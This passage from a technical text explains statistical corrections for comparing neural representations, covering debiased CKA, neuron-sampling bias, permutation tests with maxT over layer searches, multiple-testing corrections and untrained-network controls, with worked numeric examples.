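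In 2012 Song and colleagues published an estimator that replaces each expectation with an average over distinct inputs, so an input never meets itself. With 1,024 inputs there are about a trillion ways to choose four in order, but algebra reduces the averages to a few sums. Set both diagonals to zero. Let rᵢ and sᵢ be the sums of row i in K and L, and let R and S be the totals of the two tables. Then

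unbiased HSIC = [Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ − 2 Σ rᵢsᵢ / (n − 2) + RS / ((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3)).

For the four pictures, the bracket is 28 − 100 + 66.7, or −5.3. Debiased CKA uses this estimator in all three places where CKA needs an HSIC:

debiased CKA = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y)).

Each bracket in the denominator is 172 − 100 + 66.7, or 138.7, so the score is −5.3 / 138.7 = −0.04. Debiased CKA runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means less agreement than the chance average. This fits the earlier result for these pictures, where the raw CKA was 0.47 and the average over all pairings was 0.49.

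Debiased CKA averages exactly zero over all possible shuffles of the rows, whatever the widths and effective dimensions. As with raw CKA, shuffling changes only the numerator, and the averages of its three terms cancel. When the true CKA is not zero, some bias remains, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator.

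### Tests on noise, brains and language models

Murphy and colleagues found that debiased CKA stayed near zero in the random-matrix simulation where raw CKA rose with the number of columns. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, with 200 inputs and 8,192 random features on each side, in which raw CKA was 0.976 and debiased CKA was 0.001.

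Debiased CKA also stays near zero on real activations when researchers shuffle the rows. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports scores of at most 0.00054 for shuffled pairs with 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 or 2,048 features. This is an easier test, since even raw CKA would have a baseline below 0.08 at that sample size.

Murphy and colleagues' results on brain recordings show how the correction can change a conclusion. They compared two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with functional MRI (fMRI) responses to 720 pictures and magnetoencephalography (MEG) responses to 1,854, using three participants for each. Raw CKA rose from layer to layer for both kinds of recording. But in the MEG data, raw CKA was just as high after shuffling, and debiased CKA was about zero. In the fMRI data, debiased CKA was small but positive, and the effect disappeared after shuffling.

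The fMRI scores also reproduced the earlier finding that early visual regions match early network layers and later regions match later ones. Murphy and colleagues then shuffled a growing share of the rows. The score for the primary visual cortex (V1) fell gradually, as it should if the agreement depends on the pictures. The score for a left scene-selective region, which had shown no agreement before the shuffling, did not change.

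In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 captions, and compared its activations with those of the vision model DINOv2 for the matching images. Averaging the activations over 128 generated tokens gave a debiased CKA of 0.41, compared with 0.29 for the best single token. Averaging also reduces noise, so they used debiased CKA to test whether less noise could raise the score without any shared content, and ruled this out.

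Wang and colleagues added random noise to the averaged activations 100 times. The noise lowered debiased CKA when the image-caption pairs were correct and made no systematic difference when they were shuffled. Raw CKA rose with the noise, as the baseline predicts, because noise of equal strength in every direction raises the effective dimension. They report that shuffling the pairs also raised raw CKA. The added noise is the likelier cause of that rise, since shuffling alone should lower the score of related representations by removing their real agreement while leaving the baseline unchanged.

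The correction can be modest for trained language models. Tang and colleagues compared 14 models from seven families on 200 prompts, and pairs from different families averaged 0.72 before debiasing and 0.65 after. Under the simple formula for related networks, this drop implies a baseline of only about 0.2. The baseline would be above 0.9 if the models spread their variance evenly over thousands of features, so most of the variance must lie in relatively few directions.

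A debiased score of 0.65 rules out independence but leaves many other possible explanations. When Tang and colleagues gave seven of these architectures random weights, the untrained models had an average debiased CKA of 0.46 with one another. The models had all received the same prompts, so their rows were not independent.

### Recordings of only some neurons

Debiased CKA corrects for a limited sample of inputs. Chun and colleagues object that it does not correct for a limited sample of neurons, and that Murphy and colleagues' test on random matrices could not detect this. With unlimited inputs, the CKA of unrelated random matrices is zero at any width, so a debiased score of zero on these matrices shows only that the correction for inputs works.

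The size of the downward bias from recording too few neurons depends on the numbers recorded, qx and qy, and on the effective dimensions of the full populations, Dx and Dy. If every neuron has the same variance and random error is small, Chun and colleagues' approximation is

average debiased CKA ≈ true CKA / √((1 + (Dx − 1)/qx)(1 + (Dy − 1)/qy)).

Suppose two populations have identical representations with an effective dimension of 300. Debiased CKA would average 0.40 instead of 1 with 200 neurons recorded from each population, and 0.87 with 2,000. Because the error multiplies the true score, a true score of zero stays at zero.

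The cause is similar to the problem with the diagonal, but it involves neurons instead of inputs. HSIC(X, X), which appears in the denominator, averages the squared covariances over all pairs of neurons in X, including each neuron paired with itself. Those same-neuron pairs contribute squared variances, which make the denominator too large. The numerator has no such terms when it pairs neurons from two different populations. Chun and colleagues' estimator leaves same-neuron pairs out of the denominator. When researchers compare the same neurons across two repeats of an experiment, the estimator also leaves these pairs out of the numerator.

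Chun and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated populations with a true CKA of 1 and recovered that value even from small samples of neurons. They then used recordings from V1 and two later visual areas, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), in two monkeys that had viewed natural images. Two separate sets of electrodes in the same area of the same animal should agree perfectly on average. Debiased CKA between such sets fell well short of 1 and depended on the number of electrodes, while the new estimator stayed close to 1.

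Between the two animals, the new estimator gave about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. These scores can serve as ceilings for comparisons with networks. IT matched the late layers of ResNet18 and CORnet-S less well than V1 matched the early layers. But the match between the animals was also lower for IT, by a similar factor, so the networks reached about the same fraction of the ceiling in all three areas. The older estimators could not show this reliably because their scores for V4 and IT were still changing when Chun and colleagues used every available electrode.

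The correction assumes that the recorded neurons are a random sample. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), electrodes concentrated in one patch of cortex over-represent some kinds of neuron, and adding electrodes in the same patch does not remove the error. Researchers can reweight the neurons if they know how likely each kind was to be recorded, but they can't recover a kind they never recorded.

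For artificial networks, debiased CKA is enough when researchers have every feature of the layers they compare. Chun and colleagues' estimator is useful when researchers compare random subsets of features or treat a whole layer as a sample from a much larger population of possible features.

### Corrections for other scores

Statisticians had a similar correction for the RV coefficient, the older name for linear CKA. The modified RV coefficient, which Smilde and colleagues introduced in 2009, sets the diagonals of the two centred tables to zero and otherwise keeps the formula. For the four pictures it is 28 / 172, or 0.16. Centring still makes the off-diagonal entries negative on average, so the mean coefficient over all 24 pairings is 0.19 instead of zero. With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 Gaussian features, the remaining baseline is about 0.001. In Murphy and colleagues' simulation, the modified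 coefficient stayed as flat as debiased CKA, but they did not use it further because it covers only the linear case.

RSA has a different bias when measurements are noisy. If a brain region responds identically to two pictures, noise still makes the recorded responses differ, so the measured distance between them is above zero. A cross-validated distance removes this bias by using two independent recordings. It multiplies the difference between the responses in one recording by the corresponding difference in the other, feature by feature, and sums the products. Because the noise in the two recordings is unrelated, the result averages zero when the true responses are the same, and individual estimates can be negative.

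The errors in these distances are also correlated, because many distances involve the same picture. Whitening accounts for those correlations when comparing two distance tables. Gröger and colleagues list a 2021 method by Diedrichsen and colleagues that combines cross-validated distances with whitening. This method matters mainly for brain data, since a network that always gives identical activations for the same input has no measurement noise to remove. *Contravariance Theory* notes that repeated measurements don't correct for a poor sample of neurons or inputs.

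Xiong and colleagues avoid the remaining bias of CKA by replacing the ratio with a distance, the centred kernel distance (CKD):

CKD² = HSIC(X, X) + HSIC(Y, Y) − 2 HSIC(X, Y).

Leaving out same-input and same-neuron pairs gives an unbiased estimator of each part, and therefore of the squared distance. Xiong and colleagues also prove that the estimator's error shrinks as the numbers of inputs and neurons grow, at a rate that does not depend on the dimension of the input space. However, CKD has no fixed maximum and depends on the scale of the activations. A CKD of zero means that the two networks have the same similarity structure, whereas a debiased CKA of zero means no agreement beyond chance.

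### Spread, p-values and selection

Debiasing brings the average score of unrelated pairs to zero, but individual scores still vary around it. Over the 24 pairings of the four pictures, debiased CKA ranges from −0.85 to 1.00. In this example the correction changes the scores but not their order, so half of the pairings still score at least as high as the true one, and the p-value stays at 0.50.

Debiased CKA scores have less spread when the sample is larger. For unrelated Gaussian representations with 1,024 features and 1,024 inputs, their standard deviation is about 0.0014, so a score of 0.01 would be strong evidence of a relation. Real inputs often come in groups, such as several photographs of the same building, which can make the spread much larger, and the score alone doesn't show whether this has happened.

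To estimate the spread of CKD, Xiong and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which resamples inputs and neurons with replacement. This can shift the centre of the resampled scores, because when an input is drawn twice, its similarity with itself also appears off the diagonal, where the estimator does not remove it. Xiong and colleagues warn that the bootstrap is unreliable when CKD is close to zero, and suggest a permutation test instead. The bootstrap is also unreliable for the unbiased HSIC estimator when the representations are unrelated, so testing whether they are related at all requires a permutation null too.

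Debiasing also does not account for choosing the best of many scores. Gröger and colleagues reviewed earlier corrections, including those of Murphy, Chun, Smilde and Diedrichsen, and found that none handles this selection. Huh and colleagues' protocol can involve 768 pairs of layers. If the scores for those pairs were independent normal draws around zero with a standard deviation of 0.0014, the highest would average about 0.0045. With 200 inputs instead of 1,024, it would average about 0.023. The true inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar representations, but how much smaller depends on the networks.

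## Permutation tests for one comparison and for a search over layers

Shuffling the rows of one representation shows how much scores vary by chance, and how much higher chance scores get when the reported score is the best of many. The method works for any similarity score, without a formula for the baseline or the assumption that the features are Gaussian.

### From disease outbreaks to network layers

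Nathan Mantel, a biostatistician at the US National Institutes of Health, published the method in 1967 to study clusters of disease. If an illness spreads by contact, cases that are close in space should also tend to be close in time. Mantel's statistic multiplies the distance in space by the distance in time for every pair of cases and adds up the products. The pairs are not independent, just as the distances in RSA are not. The usual remedy, according to the software guide *Mantel's method*, is to shuffle the times among the places repeatedly and recalculate the statistic each time.

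A comparison of two networks has the same form, with X in place of the locations and Y in place of the times. RSA with shuffled inputs is Mantel's test on ranked distances, and the numerator of CKA is Mantel's sum with inner products instead of distances. According to the guide, a non-linear dependence of time on space may not give a significant result. Similarly, a shuffle test on two networks can detect only the kind of relation that the chosen score measures. In the toy example, mutual kNN gave a p-value of 1 for two networks that hold identical information about four pictures.

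For 1,024 inputs, the number of possible shuffles has 2,640 digits, so researchers almost always draw a random subset, as Dwass proposed in 1957.

### One comparison, step by step

Gröger and colleagues turn the shuffled scores into a p-value and a calibrated score. The researcher chooses the number of shuffles K (here 200) and the accepted false-positive rate α (here 0.05), then proceeds as follows.

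1. Compute the score s for the true pairing of the rows.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y at random, leave X alone, and recompute the score. Repeat this K times.
3. Sort all K + 1 scores, including s, from lowest to highest. The critical value τ is the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. With 200 shuffles it is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as s, and compute p = (1 + count) / (K + 1).
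5. Compute the calibrated score, (s − τ) / (1 − τ), and replace it with 0 if it is negative.

The calibrated score is 1 for identical representations and 0 for any pair whose raw score s does not exceed τ. A positive value implies a p-value of at most 10/201, or just under 0.05. The 1 in the formula is the highest possible value of the raw score. If a raw score has no known maximum, Gröger and colleagues report s − τ instead.

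A permutation test runs quickly for most scores. Shuffling doesn't change which inputs are similar within Y, so each network's table of similarities or neighbours can be built once, and each shuffle only relabels rows. Gröger and colleagues measured 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA and 52 for mutual kNN, with 200 shuffles on an old consumer graphics card. CCA and Procrustes take longer because each shuffle requires a new matrix decomposition.

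They also repeated the procedure with 50 random seeds to see how many shuffles it needs. The critical value settled after about 50 shuffles, and the calibrated scores of unrelated pairs settled after 100 to 200. They recommend at least 200 shuffles, and on their project page they suggest 1,000 to 10,000 for headline results.

### Why the p-value is valid

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that if the null hypothesis is true, (X, Y) has the same joint distribution as (X, shuffled Y) for every shuffle. This holds when the inputs are independent draws from one source and X is unrelated to Y.

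The true pairing is then simply one more random pairing. Its score and the K shuffled scores are interchangeable, so if there are no ties, the true score is equally likely to be the highest, the second highest, or at any other rank down to the lowest. Let R be its rank from the top. R is 1 plus the number of shuffled scores that beat it, so p = R / (K + 1). For p to be at most α, R must be at most α(K + 1), and therefore

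P(p ≤ α) = ⌊α(K + 1)⌋ / (K + 1) ≤ α,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 200 shuffles and α = 0.05, the probability of a false positive is 10/201. Ties can only increase R, which makes the test more cautious. The argument does not involve width, effective dimension or the formula for the score, so it works equally well for CKA, mutual kNN and any score that researchers may invent later.

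The added 1 in the p-value counts the true pairing, which is one of the possible pairings. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact when the random shuffles are all effectively different from one another and from the true pairing. With a thousand inputs, repeats are so unlikely that this condition hardly matters.

Many programs leave out the 1 and can therefore return a p-value of zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, point out that a complete list of shuffles could never give zero, since it includes the true pairing. They are most concerned about multiple-testing corrections, because a p-value of zero passes any threshold. Suppose a researcher tests 204 unrelated pairs of models with 200 shuffles each. In each test, the true pairing has a 1/201 chance of beating all the shuffles, so about one of the 204 pairs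 of models would get a p-value of zero and survive even the strictest correction.

### Inputs that come in groups

Exchangeability fails when inputs come in groups. Suppose a sample has 16 nearly identical photographs of each of 64 buildings, and two unrelated representations each have an effective dimension of 30. The sample effectively contains 64 inputs, so the formula for chance CKA gives 30 / (30 + 64), or 0.32. But shuffling all 1,024 rows breaks up the groups, so the shuffled scores average only 0.02. The test would produce overwhelming evidence of a relation between representations that share only the grouping of the photographs.

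Restricting the shuffles fixes this. *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, a paper on brain imaging, describes two ways. Whole-block shuffling exchanges complete groups and keeps the order within each group. In the example, it moves all 16 photographs of a building together, and the shuffled scores correctly average about 0.32. Within-block shuffling keeps every photograph with its own building and changes only the order inside the group. It suits a researcher who already knows that both networks recognise buildings and wants to test whether they also agree on differences between photographs of the same building.

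Restricting the shuffles somewhat reduces statistical power (the chance of detecting a real relation). If the four toy pictures can be shuffled only within their kind, animal or vehicle, there are four possible pairings, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.25. *Multi-level block permutation* reports that restricted shuffling controls false positives even when observations depend strongly on one another, and that the loss of power should be small in large datasets. Researchers still have to know the groups, and a collection of web images may contain unlabelled near-duplicates.

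### What the calibrated score recovers

Calibration works well for the related networks described earlier, which had a true CKA of 0.25 and equal widths. On 1,024 inputs, the pair with 1,024 features had a raw CKA of 0.63 against a chance level of 0.50, and the pair with 4,096 features had 0.85 against 0.80. Chance scores vary so little here that τ is almost equal to their average. Without rounding, the first raw score is 0.625, and the calibrated scores are

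(0.625 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.25 and (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25.

The apparent gain from width disappears, and both results match the true value.

The match depends on equal effective dimensions. Let c be the true CKA, and let a and b be the effective dimensions of X and Y divided by the number of inputs. Under the same Gaussian approximation, the accidental covariances add √(ab) to the numerator, while the denominator grows by a factor of √((1 + a)(1 + b)):

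raw CKA ≈ (c + √(ab)) / √((1 + a)(1 + b)).

Setting c to zero gives the chance level. Subtracting that level and dividing by 1 minus that level gives

calibrated CKA ≈ c / (√((1 + a)(1 + b)) − √(ab)).

If a and b are equal, the divisor is 1 and the calibrated score is correct. Otherwise the divisor is greater than 1 and the score is too low. With a = 0.01 and b = 1, the divisor is 1.32, so a true CKA of 0.20 becomes 0.15.

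The next table shows how this could affect a trend. X has an effective dimension of about 10, the true CKA is always 0.20, and there are 1,024 inputs. Only the effective dimension of Y changes. (At the higher values, Y must have a few strong directions that it shares with X and many weak ones, because a CKA of 0.20 would otherwise be impossible.)

| Effective dimension of Y | Raw CKA | Chance CKA | Calibrated CKA |
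|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 102 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 1,024 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

If larger language models spread their variance over more directions while the vision model stays the same, their calibrated CKA could fall even though their similarity to the vision model did not change. In this example, the raw score is closer to the truth. Debiased CKA avoids this problem by correcting the numerator and both parts of the denominator separately, so its average would be close to 0.20 in every row.

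Gröger and colleagues compared calibrated and debiased CKA on simulated data with 1,024 inputs and a range of widths, and the two agreed closely. But the simulation used the same width for both representations, the case where the formula predicts agreement, and did not test representations with very different effective dimensions.

In the same experiment, Chun and colleagues' estimator stayed near its maximum at every width when there was a shared signal. Gröger and colleagues explain that it corrects for dependence between features, which their simulated data lacked. The estimator may instead have measured the similarity of the shared signal without the noise, which would be close to 1. It leaves each feature's comparison with itself out of the denominator, and noise that is independent across features contributes mainly to those comparisons.

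Gröger and colleagues also tried subtracting the average of the shuffled scores, with and without dividing by the distance from that average to the maximum, and both versions removed the chance component too. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores instead gives a z-score, which behaved poorly when the null distribution was skewed. A z-score is also a poor measure of similarity. In the example with 1,024 features, the raw score of 0.625 is about 180 standard deviations above chance, mostly because chance scores vary so little in a sample of that size.

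The calibrated score also depends on the scale of the original score. Taking the square root of CKA, for example, would not change the ranking of scores or the p-value, but it would change a calibrated score of 0.25 to 0.28. Calibrated scores from different measures are therefore not directly comparable, even though they all run from 0 to 1. When τ reaches the maximum of the score, there is no range above τ left to rescale. In that case, Gröger and colleagues advise using more inputs, reducing the number of features, or choosing a different score.

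### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so many compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score. Even if every pair is unrelated, the highest score will be above average by chance, and it tends to rise with the number of pairs. The highest of four independent, normally distributed scores averages about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean. The highest of 768 averages about 3.2, and the highest of 16,384 about 4.0. The increase is smaller in real networks because neighbouring layers are similar.

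Gröger and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average maximum of M scores, whether or not the layers are independent. If each score's upper tail above the mean μ is no heavier than that of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average maximum is at most μ + 3σ√(log M). The proof uses the fact that the probability of at least one score passing a threshold can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities.

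How much this matters depends on the score. For mutual kNN with 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the baseline is 0.0098, and the standard deviation is about 0.001 if inputs are independent. The highest score among 768 independent pairs would average about 0.013. Koepke and colleagues report a cross-modal score of 0.135, which would then be about 10 times its baseline instead of 14 times.

For CKA, searching over layers usually raises the chance score much less than width does. In an example from the calculator on Gröger and colleagues' project page, with 128 inputs and about 256 features, width contributes 0.669 to the chance score and the search adds at most 0.156, according to an upper-bound formula. With Gaussian features, the standard deviation of CKA would be only about 0.004, so the best of 16,384 independent pairs would score only about 0.015 above the average.

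Searching over layers can make a p-value misleading even when it raises the similarity score only slightly. If a researcher tests 768 pairs of unrelated layers at α = 0.05, and the tests are independent, about 38 pairs will pass by chance, and at least one almost certainly will. The p-value of the best pair therefore means little unless the test accounts for the search.

### Shuffling all layers together

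The solution is to repeat the whole search after every shuffle. Each time, the researcher applies the same shuffle to the rows of every layer in the second network, recomputes the scores for all pairs of layers, and keeps only the maximum. After K shuffles there are K maxima to compare with the maximum for the true pairing. The formulas for τ, the p-value and the calibrated score stay the same. Westfall and Young described this method, called maxT, in 1993, and Gröger and colleagues extend it to other summaries, such as the average of the five best pairs.

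All layers must receive the same shuffle. This keeps their rows matched with one another, so the similarity between layers stays the same. Shuffling each layer separately would make the scores less correlated and their maximum too high, so the test would miss real relations. With a common shuffle, the rank argument applies to the maxima however strongly the layers correlate.

Calibrating each pair of layers and then taking the maximum doesn't correct for the search over layers. An unrelated pair has a calibrated score of 0 about 95% of the time and a small positive score otherwise. With four independent pairs, the maximum is positive in about 19% of cases. With 16,384 pairs, roughly 800 have positive scores, and the maximum is the largest of these.

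*From Plato to Aristotle* proves that calibrating the maximum itself can reverse the order of two pairs of models if each model pair's threshold is close to the highest chance baseline among its layer pairs. Suppose the best layer pair scores 0.30 for a small language model and 0.35 for a large one, and both layer pairs have a baseline of 0.05. Suppose also that the highest baseline in the search is 0.10 for the small model and 0.30 for the large one. The calibrated maxima are then about 0.22 and 0.07, so the large model appears less similar. Using the best layer pairs' own baselines would give about 0.26 and 0.32, which preserves the original order.

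In the example, one wide layer with a high baseline sets the threshold for the whole model, even though a different layer had the best score. Mutual kNN avoids this because every pair of layers has the same baseline, k/(n − 1). For CKA, a researcher could search over debiased scores, whose baseline is zero for every pair, and still use maxT to account for the search. One very noisy pair of layers could still raise the threshold, but width alone would no longer do so.

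### Tests on simulated representations

Gröger and colleagues tested the procedure for single comparisons on independent random representations with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 features. They used 200 shuffles and α = 0.05. The false positive rate stayed at or below 5% in all the settings they report, while raw scores rose with width as expected. When they added a shared signal in only a few directions, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength.

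The false-positive rates mainly confirm that the software works, since the proof already guarantees them for independent rows. The detection tests are more informative, because a procedure that rarely detects anything would also have few false positives. In further simulations, the team varied both the signal and the noise, using Gaussian, Laplace and heavy-tailed distributions and mixtures of Gaussians. When noise overwhelmed the signal, raw scores were still around 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores were close to zero. Signals spread over five or ten directions remained detectable under more noise than signals in a single direction.

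The layer-search simulation used pairs of networks with between 2 and 128 layers each, giving 4 to 16,384 layer pairs. All layers were independent noise with eight times as many features as inputs. The highest raw CKA was larger for 128 layers than for 2, and calibrating each pair separately did not remove the increase. When the maximum itself was calibrated, it stayed flat as the number of layers grew. Independent layers are the worst case for this kind of inflation, so the simulation shows that the correction works but not how much inflation to expect in trained networks.

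One further simulation is harder to interpret. Gröger and colleagues passed the same Gaussian inputs through two unrelated random networks, some linear and some non-linear, and report that calibrated CKA stayed at zero at every width. This result must depend on how many numbers each input contains. For random linear networks that turn m input numbers into d features, the expected products of the weights give a true CKA of about d / (d + m), even with an unlimited number of inputs. This is 0.5 when d equals m, and a calibrated score near zero is possible only if m is much larger than d. In general, shuffling does not remove similarity that comes from shared inputs, so researchers still need untrained networks as controls.

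### Choosing the layers on separate inputs

A researcher can also avoid correcting for the search by splitting the inputs. With 1,024 image-caption pairs, the researcher could use 512 to find the best pair of layers and the other 512 to compute the real and shuffled scores for those two layers alone. Chance patterns in the second 512 can't affect the choice of layers, so the ordinary test for a single comparison is valid. If the inputs come in groups, each group has to stay in one half.

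When the networks really are related, the maximum score tends to overestimate the similarity of the best pair, because pairs whose scores are too high by luck are more likely to be chosen. Splitting avoids this bias by scoring the chosen pair on separate inputs. MaxT gives a valid p-value, but it does not estimate how much luck contributed to the winning score. Splitting also uses the chosen pair's own baseline, which prevents the reversal in the example of the small and large language models.

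Splitting leaves fewer inputs for the final score. Halving the inputs from 1,024 to 512 raises chance CKA from 0.43 to 0.60 for 768 directions of equal variance, and doubles the baseline of mutual kNN from about 0.01 to 0.02. It also doubles the spread of debiased CKA for unrelated networks. The first half, also being smaller, may not select the best pair of layers. Swapping the halves and averaging the two scores recovers some precision, but the two results are not independent, so a researcher can't combine their p-values as if they came from separate experiments. When inputs are plentiful, these drawbacks are small and splitting is simpler. With a thousand inputs or fewer, maxT makes better use of the data if the aim is only to detect a relation.

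### Many pairs of models

MaxT corrects for the search over layers within one pair of models, but a study that compares many pairs also needs a correction across pairs. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests m. This keeps the probability of declaring even one unrelated pair to be related at or below α. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is never less powerful. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

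The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits only the expected share of false positives among the accepted pairs. It compares the j-th smallest of the m p-values with jα/m, finds the largest j for which the p-value is at or below that threshold, and accepts the pairs with the j smallest p-values. This example has five pairs and α = 0.05.

| p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|
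| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.03 |
| 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni, with a threshold of 0.01 for every pair, accepts only the first pair. Holm accepts two and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four. Holm suits a claim that every pair on a list is related, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a survey in which a few errors are tolerable. The standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence. Pairs that share a model are not independent, so the guarantee applies to them only if their dependence takes one of those forms.

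With too few shuffles, no pair can pass these corrections, however similar the models are. With K = 200, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, but Bonferroni for 204 pairs requires 0.05/204, or about 0.00025. Holm's first step uses the same threshold, so no pair would pass it either. Raising K to 500 only lowers the smallest p-value to about 0.002. A researcher would need at least 4,079 shuffles per pair.

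Benjamini–Hochberg can find significant pairs with fewer shuffles because its threshold becomes more lenient when many pairs have small p-values. With K = 200, pairs at the minimum p-value count as significant if at least 21 of the 204 reach it. With K = 500, nine are enough. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) combines maxT across layers with Benjamini–Hochberg across the 204 pairs formed by 12 language models and 17 vision models, using 500 shuffles. The paper applies the correction separately to each similarity measure, so the limit on false positives holds within each measure but not automatically across all of them together.

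### Significance and size

Passing any of these tests shows only that two representations are related, not how strongly. For example, if two networks with 1,024 equally important features each are compared on 1,024 inputs, a true CKA of 0.01 would raise the average raw score from 0.500 to 0.505, about seven standard deviations above chance. With 200 shuffles, the p-value would almost certainly be 1/201, the same as for a true CKA of 0.25. The calibrated scores would distinguish the two cases, at about 0.01 and 0.25.

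More shuffles would not help much, because both p-values would fall to the new minimum. In Gröger and colleagues' comparisons of trained models, all 204 pairs are significant for both local and global scores, mostly with p-values at or near the minimum. Any difference in how similarity changes with capability therefore has to come from the sizes of the scores.

A calibrated score of zero means only that the uncalibrated score did not exceed the critical value τ, which can happen to related networks if there are too few inputs. The cut-off at zero also distorts averages and trends. For unrelated pairs, it keeps the scores that exceed τ by chance and sets the rest to zero, so the average is slightly positive. For weakly related pairs, it hides differences below τ, so a steady rise in similarity can look like a flat line followed by a sudden increase. Researchers can avoid both effects by using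 debiased scores, or calibrated scores without the cut-off, for averages and trends, and using the p-values separately to decide which pairs are related.

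## Untrained networks, input similarity and other control models

Two networks that process the same pictures are almost never independent, whatever they have learned, so a shuffle test with enough inputs will usually find a relationship between them. Gröger and colleagues' null hypothesis is that two representations have no relationship beyond each one's own marginal statistics, so a shared response to brightness is enough to reject it.

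Other controls leave one ordinary source of similarity in place. If the real score is still higher, that source can't explain all of it.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Shuffling all rows | Chance |
| Untrained networks | Architecture and input statistics |
| Removing input similarity | Similarity already present in the pixels or text |
| Simple features | Brightness, word counts, caption length |
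| Shuffling within categories | Agreement on broad categories alone |
| Random directions, same spectrum | The way variance is spread over directions |
| Noise passed through the analysis | Structure that the analysis creates |

Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing another. Two trained networks can have representations far more similar than those of untrained networks even if they share only coarse distinctions, such as animals versus vehicles.

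### Untrained networks

Researchers use untrained networks as controls by giving them the same inputs as the trained networks and repeating the same preprocessing and layer search, ideally with several random initializations. They can compare the untrained networks with one another to measure how much agreement arises without training, or with trained networks to measure how much of the trained structure was present from the start. The two comparisons can give very different results.

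In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave 162 trained vision models 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and broke each model's table of image similarities into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every image a weight, which might be high for animals and low for everything else. They matched each model's dimensions one-to-one with those of every other model, calibrated the agreement against 1,000 shuffles, and averaged it for each dimension. This average, which they call universality, is near 0 for a dimension that recurs no more than expected by chance and 1 for one that recurs exactly in every model.

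| Dimensions from | Compared with | Mean universality |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Trained models | 0.030 |
| Pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Trained models | Other trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Other untrained networks | 0.223 |

(Noise scores slightly above zero because Mahner and colleagues set negative calibrated scores to zero.)

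The untrained networks, which covered 79 architectures, were on average about as similar to one another as the trained models were. The two averages, 0.223 and 0.196, come from different sets of networks, so the gap between them means little. But the structure that untrained networks share is almost absent from the trained models. These results support the claim that training produces a particular shared structure, but not the claim that it makes vision networks more alike overall.

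Comparisons with brains and behaviour only partly separate the two kinds of shared structure. Trained models with higher universality were better at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques (correlation 0.74), but untrained networks showed no such relation (0.06). Mahner and colleagues also used the models to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. On this task, universality correlated with accuracy even among untrained networks (0.67), although their average accuracy was 0.352, barely above chance (0.333). Trained models averaged 0.438.

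In Tang and colleagues' comparison of language models, trained models from different families scored only about 1.4 times as high as untrained ones. *The Platonic Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting self-supervised encoders from tampering, reports alignment 30 to 100 times higher for trained models than for randomly initialised ones, and concludes that learning causes the effect. These ratios depend heavily on how close the untrained score is to zero. A trained score of 0.30 is 30 times an untrained score of 0.01 and 100 times one of 0.003, although the difference between trained and untrained scores is nearly the same in both cases.

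Untrained networks have also exposed a weakness in research on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope these features correspond to concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained such autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Another language model wrote a description of each feature, then used the description to judge which words in a text activate that feature. In the larger models, features from random networks often scored about as well as features from trained ones.

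Scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues replaced the vector for each token (a word or word fragment) with new random numbers at every occurrence. A consistent vector for each token may therefore be enough for a good score, even if the network has learned nothing. Another measure did separate trained from random models, as features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models mostly still responded to one or a few. The choice of inputs matters too, since earlier work on chess found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

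Heap and colleagues tested the quality of features within one network. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares features between networks, using 40,000 tokens. SVCCA and RSA scores were very low between features from random and trained networks, and higher between features from two autoencoders trained on the same trained model. This is good evidence that the trained features differ from the random ones. It doesn't show how similar random networks are to each other, and in Mahner and colleagues' data random networks scored high on similarity to each other even though they had little in common with trained networks. The trained model was also small (Pythia-70m), and Heap and colleagues found that trained and random networks were easier to tell apart at small sizes.

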